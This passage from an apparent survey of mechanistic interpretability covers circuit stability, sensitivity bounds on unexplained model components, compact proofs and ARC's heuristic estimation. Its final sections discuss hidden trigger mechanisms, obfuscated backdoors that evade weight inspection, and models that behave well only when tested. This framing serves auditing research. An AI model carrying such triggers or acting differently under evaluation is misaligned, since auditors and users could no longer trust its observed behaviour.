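| Extra accuracy lost from deleting the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Such a circuit may mostly consist of components that the model needs for any task. Addition was an exception, since deleting the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

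Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. Deleting them usually damaged their own task much more than other tasks, so they did contain something task-specific, but they left out about 96% of the neurons selected on a typical example. SAE features did not solve the problem in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested them. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

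The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared nodes as a fraction of all nodes in either circuit), while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The general contrast in the table held for both methods, but whether a particular component counts as part of a task's circuit would often depend on the method.

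### Bias and variance

A circuit can also change when the researcher uses a different sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat each connection's average effect over all relevant prompts as the quantity to estimate. A circuit is then the set of connections whose estimated effects pass some selection rule.

Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured connections in GPT-2 small by exact intervention, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

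They then repeated the whole circuit search on different data, using three models and three standard tasks. One method was the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with repeats allowed. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits and the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Overlap between circuits | Circuit's answer differs from the model's |
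|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits with 100 connections each and an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 connections. The bootstrap may look worse than new data partly because each sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts.

Changing the method while keeping the data fixed could have a larger effect. For a task about choosing a later year, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits shared only 3 connections but were almost equally accurate, disagreeing with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts. On the other two tasks, every setting gave circuits that disagreed with this model on 69% to 82% of prompts. So some of the instability comes from circuits that researchers would have good reason to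 reject.

Debiasing doesn't remove the variation that comes from sampling prompts. Suppose a connection belongs in the circuit if its average effect is above 0.10, its true average is 0.105, and its effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 100 prompts the standard error is 0.01, so an unbiased estimate will be above the threshold about 69% of the time. Two independent samples of that size will give different results about 43% of the time. With 10,000 prompts the standard error falls to 0.001, and nearly every sample will put the connection in the circuit.

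Suppose a gradient approximation underestimates the effect by 0.02. Its estimates centre on 0.085, and with 10,000 prompts it almost always leaves the connection out, so the extra data makes the circuit stable but wrong. Correcting the approximation with exact interventions, as in prediction-powered inference, would move the centre back to 0.105. At 100 prompts, the correction would make the circuit less stable, because samples using the biased estimate give different results only about 12% of the time.

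Even an unbiased estimate from unlimited prompts might not identify a single circuit, because several circuits can reproduce a behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem from instability, which better methods or more data might reduce. They recommend reporting results from at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections.

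## Bounds when the remainder has not been modelled

Much of the remainder in large language models will probably stay unexplained for some time. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to near-term safety work, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words. Researchers who make claims about the explained part therefore have to assume something about the rest.

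### What an interpretability claim assumes

An identification assumption must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed mechanism rather than merely be compatible with it. Lin and Liu's (2026) position paper, the source of the earlier list of unstated assumptions in patching studies, adds a third assumption, that the measured behaviour must reflect the property the claim is about.

For SAEs they list four assumptions. The dictionary has to recover the features the model uses, not another set that reconstructs the activations equally well. The features can't be divisible into simpler ones, each has to stand for a single concept, and together they have to include everything that affects the behaviour. The last assumption is about the remainder. There is evidence against some of the others. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a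 smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers for such assumptions. None had a section stating them, although six discussed them in part. None tested an assumption directly, but three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a validation score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as if it established the mechanism. Three more did so with caveats, and only two treated the validation score and the mechanism as separate questions.

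They then had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a dedicated section in any of them, and between 19 and 26 papers used a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how the team resolved disagreements. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to show whether the main text had a dedicated section. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on that question because it covered the main texts, though only one person coded it and the sample was not random.

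The distinction matters because a method can produce convincing results where there is nothing to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review cases where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

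Lin and Liu discuss three objections to requiring disclosure. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They answer that engineers can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. The second is that formal assumptions are premature, and they reply that authors may use any causal framework they like. The third is that disclosure could turn into boilerplate. They concede this and suggest that reviewers look for findings that would count against each assumption.

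A fourth objection is that a researcher who intervenes simply measures the result. But as with edits to single features, the researcher relies on assumptions when attributing that result to a mechanism or expecting it to hold elsewhere. Listing those assumptions doesn't show how wrong the claim would be if one failed.

### How strong the remainder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how far an estimate could be off if an assumption failed by a given amount. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) does this for omitted variables, extending the omitted-variable formula to partially linear models and many other kinds of effect.

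Let $\theta_s$ be the estimate that leaves out $U$ and $\theta$ the one that includes it. Then

$$|\theta_s - \theta| = |\rho| \times C_Y \times C_D \times S.$$

The scale $S$ comes from the recorded data. It is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the short model fails to explain, divided by the standard deviation of the part of the feature that the controls fail to predict. The other three factors depend on $U$:

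- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained output that $U$ accounts for.
- $C_D = \sqrt{R^2/(1-R^2)}$, where $R^2$ is the share of the feature's remaining variance that $U$ predicts.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors that leaving out $U$ causes in the model of the output and in the residual of the feature, after scaling that residual by its variance.

In the running example, the short regression predicts $1.3D$ when the output is $D + 0.5U$. The difference, $0.5U - 0.3D$, has variance 0.16, and $D$ has variance 1, so $S = 0.4$. Since $D$ and $U$ together determine the output, $C_Y = 1$. $U$ predicts 36% of the variance of $D$, so $C_D = \sqrt{0.36/0.64} = 0.75$. Both errors are multiples of $U - 0.6D$ with opposite signs, so $\rho = -1$. The product $0.4 \times 1 \times 0.75 = 0.3$ equals the gap between the short regression's coefficient on $D$, 1.3, and the coefficient on $D$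 in the output, 1.

A deterministic network has no noise, so the feature and the full remainder explain all of the output. If the feature's effect is constant, $C_Y$ is therefore 1, and 1 is the cautious choice in any case. Setting $|\rho|$ to 1 as well leaves

$$|\theta_s - \theta| \le S\,\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}.$$

The bound now depends on a single unknown, which is how well the remainder predicts the feature.

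| Share of the feature's variance that the remainder predicts | Largest possible bias | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.26 to 1.34 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.17 to 1.43 |
| 36% | 0.30 | 1.00 to 1.60 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 to 1.70 |
| 91.4% | 1.30 | 0 to 2.60 |
| 99% | 3.98 | −2.7 to 5.3 |

To explain away the whole effect, the remainder would have to predict at least 91.4% of the feature's variance. The earlier example, in which $D$ has no effect and a correlation of 0.956 with $U$, reaches this limit exactly, because $0.956^2 \approx 0.914$. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that when the unexplained variation is normally distributed with constant variance, the bound cannot be tightened without a further assumption.

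The bound can still be far too wide for a particular remainder. In a variation on an example in the paper, $D = U^2 + V$ and $Y = D + U$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent and normal with variance 1. $U$ predicts two thirds of the variance of $D$ and all of the unexplained output, so the bound allows a bias of 0.82. The actual bias is zero, because $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated.

Economists have to guess $R^2$, often by comparison with variables they recorded. If the best recorded predictor accounts for 5% of the treatment's variance, they might ask what would happen if the omitted variable accounted for 10%. Interpretability researchers can instead train a model to predict the feature from the recorded remainder, but its accuracy only sets a lower limit on $R^2$, since a better model might predict more. The overlap problem also applies here, because the bound is infinite if $U$ is the whole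 activation, and a narrower $U$ may leave out part of the bias.

Older methods for on-or-off treatments make the stricter assumption that $U$ can change the odds of treatment by only a limited factor in every case. If that factor never exceeds $\Lambda$, Chernozhukov and colleagues show that $C_D^2$ is at most $(\Lambda-1)^2/(4\Lambda)$ in a partially linear model. With $\Lambda = 4$, this gives $C_D \le 0.75$, the value in the running example. A bound on $C_D$ does not imply a finite $\Lambda$. If a rare state of the remainder always switches the feature on, no finite $\Lambda$ is large enough, although $R^2$ may be tiny. An average measure like $R^2$ is enough to bound an average effect, but it gives little information about what happens on the rare prompts.

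### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Another way to bound the remainder's influence is to multiply its size by the later layers' Lipschitz constant, which is the most they can amplify a change in the activation. If this constant is $L$, moving the activation by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use this to link three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs. Reconstruction error here means the length of $e$. Fidelity error is the change in the output when the model runs on the reconstruction. Completeness error is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the model's output from the features alone. Unlike the completeness scores for circuits and attribution graphs, it measures whether the features contain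 the necessary information. The three satisfy

$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The first inequality holds because decoding the features and running the rest of the model is one way to predict the output, and the best way can't be worse. The second follows from the definition of $L$. The fidelity error can be much larger than the completeness error. For example, an SAE that returned every activation at half its length would have a high fidelity error but zero completeness error, since a function of the features could double the reconstruction.

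The second inequality can be very loose. Suppose an activation has 768 entries and the output is a weighted sum of them, with a weight vector of length 2, so that $L = 2$. If the reconstruction error is 5, the output could change by up to 10. If the output is in log-odds, that is enough to turn near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance. But if the error is spread evenly over all directions, the typical change is only $10/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.36$. The bound is about 28 times the typical change because it allows for the case where the whole error lies along the weight vector. The bound gets looser with depth, because $L$ for several layers is usually bounded by multiplying their separate constants. For ten layers that could each double a difference, this gives $L = 1{,}024$.

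Kůr and colleagues tested their bounds on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five kinds of autoencoder with 5 to 50 concepts. They chose two points near the end of the network, where the remaining computation is linear and $L$ is known exactly. The actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound at one point and a tenth at the other. Training a new function to predict the output from the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the missing information seemed to be absent from the concepts rather than present but badly decoded.

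They also bound the error in attributions, which divide an output among the concepts. When both the decoder and the later computation are linear, three common attribution methods agree, and their scores add up exactly to the output computed from the reconstruction, so the only error is the fidelity error. If either is nonlinear, there is a further error, which they bound using how fast the gradient changes. With a nonlinear decoder, the resulting bound was 100 to 1,000 times the true error.

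These bounds assume the worst about the direction of the error, but they still average over inputs. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 over a million prompts could mean no error on 999,999 of them and an error of 100 on the last. To exclude that, a guarantee has to cover each input separately, as Ladner and Althoff's does for synonym swaps. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take an observation about attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most, and certify statements about it for every input within a bounded neighbourhood. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks similar guarantees for circuits, covering a whole set of inputs and the different activations that might replace the components outside the circuit. The network can still behave differently on inputs outside the chosen set.

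### Compact proofs

For a small enough model, an interpretation can help prove a statement about all inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Running a model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, would prove its accuracy. A compact proof replaces most of that computation with reasoning about how the model works. Here, the head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

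The proof assigns whatever values would reduce accuracy most to the parts of the network that the interpretation doesn't explain. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, in contrast to ablations that use zero, the mean or a random sample. The resulting lower bound on accuracy is valid even if the interpretation is wrong, though a bad interpretation makes the bound lower.

| Proof | Computation (operations) | Guaranteed accuracy |
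|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's paths and check only inputs with up to three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the more detailed interpretation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Use a simplified version of the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the simplification error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

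The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further savings in computation lower it much more. In the last row, crude worst-case reasoning about the direct path, which links the final number in the input straight to the output, was enough to destroy the guarantee. This is especially discouraging because that path contributes almost nothing to the real model's performance.

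Regrouping helps because the worst cases for separate parts may be impossible in combination. Suppose one component adds $10y$ to the correct answer's score and another subtracts $10y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Their total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each separately uses $y = 0$ in the first and $y = 1$ in the second, and gets −10. Collecting the terms in $y$ before taking the worst case gives the correct total of 0. Regrouping is a form of understanding because the researcher has to know that both components depend on $y$.

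Gross and colleagues also measure the size of the remainder by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. This count falls from about $2^{30}$ for the brute-force proof to $2^{14}$ for the second proof and $2^{13}$ for the third. It measures how much a person would still have to look up, which unexplained variance does not. Among proofs of the same type and length, those based on a more faithful interpretation tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

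The main obstacle to bounds for larger models is that small errors with no known structure accumulate. The attention scores in these models come from a product of several matrices. Approximating the final product by a simple matrix leaves a small error. But approximating each factor separately, and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way, gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude larger, which makes the accuracy guarantee trivial. For example, suppose 100 components each shift the output by 0.1, up or down. The total shift is 10 in the worst case, but its standard deviation is only 1 if the signs are independent and random.

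*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to build such proofs automatically, so that nobody has to write one by hand for each model. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs activations at many layers from a single list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the error at layer $l$, $K_l$ that layer's Lipschitz constant and $t_l$ the new error that arises there, then

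$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l.$$

With $K_l = 2$ and $t_l = 0.1$ at every layer, and no initial error, the bound after 12 layers is $0.1 \times (2^{12} - 1) \approx 410$. The real bounds are also too loose to guarantee anything about a full model, but they are informative about a single MLP layer.

Part of the new error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. In crosscoders for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature at a neuron typically supplied only 30% of the total input from features. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced reconstruction accuracy more, which limits how far this method can shrink the error.

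### Treating the remainder as random

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on this idea since 2022, when *Formalizing the presumption of independence* introduced the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and an argument about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. The estimator treats quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. A better argument can change the estimate, which is not guaranteed to be close to the true value.

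ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how this differs from ordinary testing. Suppose a network has $n$-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and the first 100 inputs tested all give an output of 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The heuristic estimator returns $100/2^n$, because it updates its estimate only for the 100 tested inputs unless it is given a structural reason to expect the others to resemble them. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

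This caution is meant to help with events too rare to sample. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes around 3 million samples, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

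ARC has made the approach work for networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, gives an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output without running it on any input. The algorithm treats the activations at each layer as normally distributed, then corrects for the most important departures from normality. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. With the computation needed for $N$ samples, it could sometimes estimate probabilities of $1/(100N)$ to within 30%.

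This is hard to extend to useful models because training can make much subtler departures from normality important. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which departures to track. The advice could be as long as the model's list of weights and need not make sense to a person. ARC therefore wants an explanation of the whole computation that an algorithm can use, whereas most interpretability researchers explain part of it to people.

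Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. They call one version of this requirement error orthogonality, which is different from Neyman orthogonality. They also found obstacles to designing an accurate estimator for two estimation problems.

### Rare mechanisms and the choice between worst case and average case

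The two approaches differ most clearly when the remainder contains a rare mechanism. Suppose an unexplained part of a network adds $z$ to the log-odds of a harmful action, where $z$ is 100 on the one in 10,000 prompts that contain a trigger phrase and 0 on the rest. Then $z$ has a mean of 0.01 and a variance of about 1.

An auditor who knows only the mean and variance of $z$, and assumes that $z$ is normally distributed, will calculate that the probability of $z$ exceeding 50 is below $10^{-500}$. An auditor who allows for any distribution with this mean and variance can use the one-sided Chebyshev bound to show that the probability is at most about 1 in 2,500. The true probability is 1 in 10,000, so the worst-case bound is much better here. But the bound would be the same if $z$ were normal and the model harmless, so a developer who rejected every model with this bound would also reject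 safe ones.

Worst-case reasoning also protects the auditor only if the estimates it uses are right. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. If it contains none, the estimated variance is 0 and the Chebyshev bound wrongly rules out the danger. A compact proof doesn't have this weakness because it works from the weights and covers every input.

The estimate in ARC's catastrophe example can fail in a similar way. If one trigger causes all three conditions, the probability of catastrophe could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate that assumes independence. ARC accepts that its estimates can fail badly when their assumptions are false. Its defence is the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that whenever a system departs far from a sensible heuristic estimate, someone could point out a structural reason. The trigger would be such a reason, and an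 estimator given the trigger as advice would get the probability right.

Even if the principle is true, the auditor still has to find the explanation. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient method could learn anything from the code beyond how the program behaves. A trigger hidden this way would look random to anyone who examined the finished weights. ARC proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, but it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind.

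In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a former ARC researcher raised another problem. Some regularities in a language model have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" often following "Barack", so an estimator has to treat them as basic facts about the data. If it can also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a basic fact, it will fail to detect a model that behaves well only because it is being tested.

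ARC replied in 2026 that it now aims to explain everything about the computation and to accept unexplained facts only about the data. It would also prefer those facts to be simple, which counts against statements about how a model always behaves, since they are roughly as complicated as the model. This makes the goal clearer but much more ambitious. ARC acknowledges that it has not yet worked out how to separate facts about the data from facts about the model when training uses real-world text.

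In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the research as two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely to be true and the second is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
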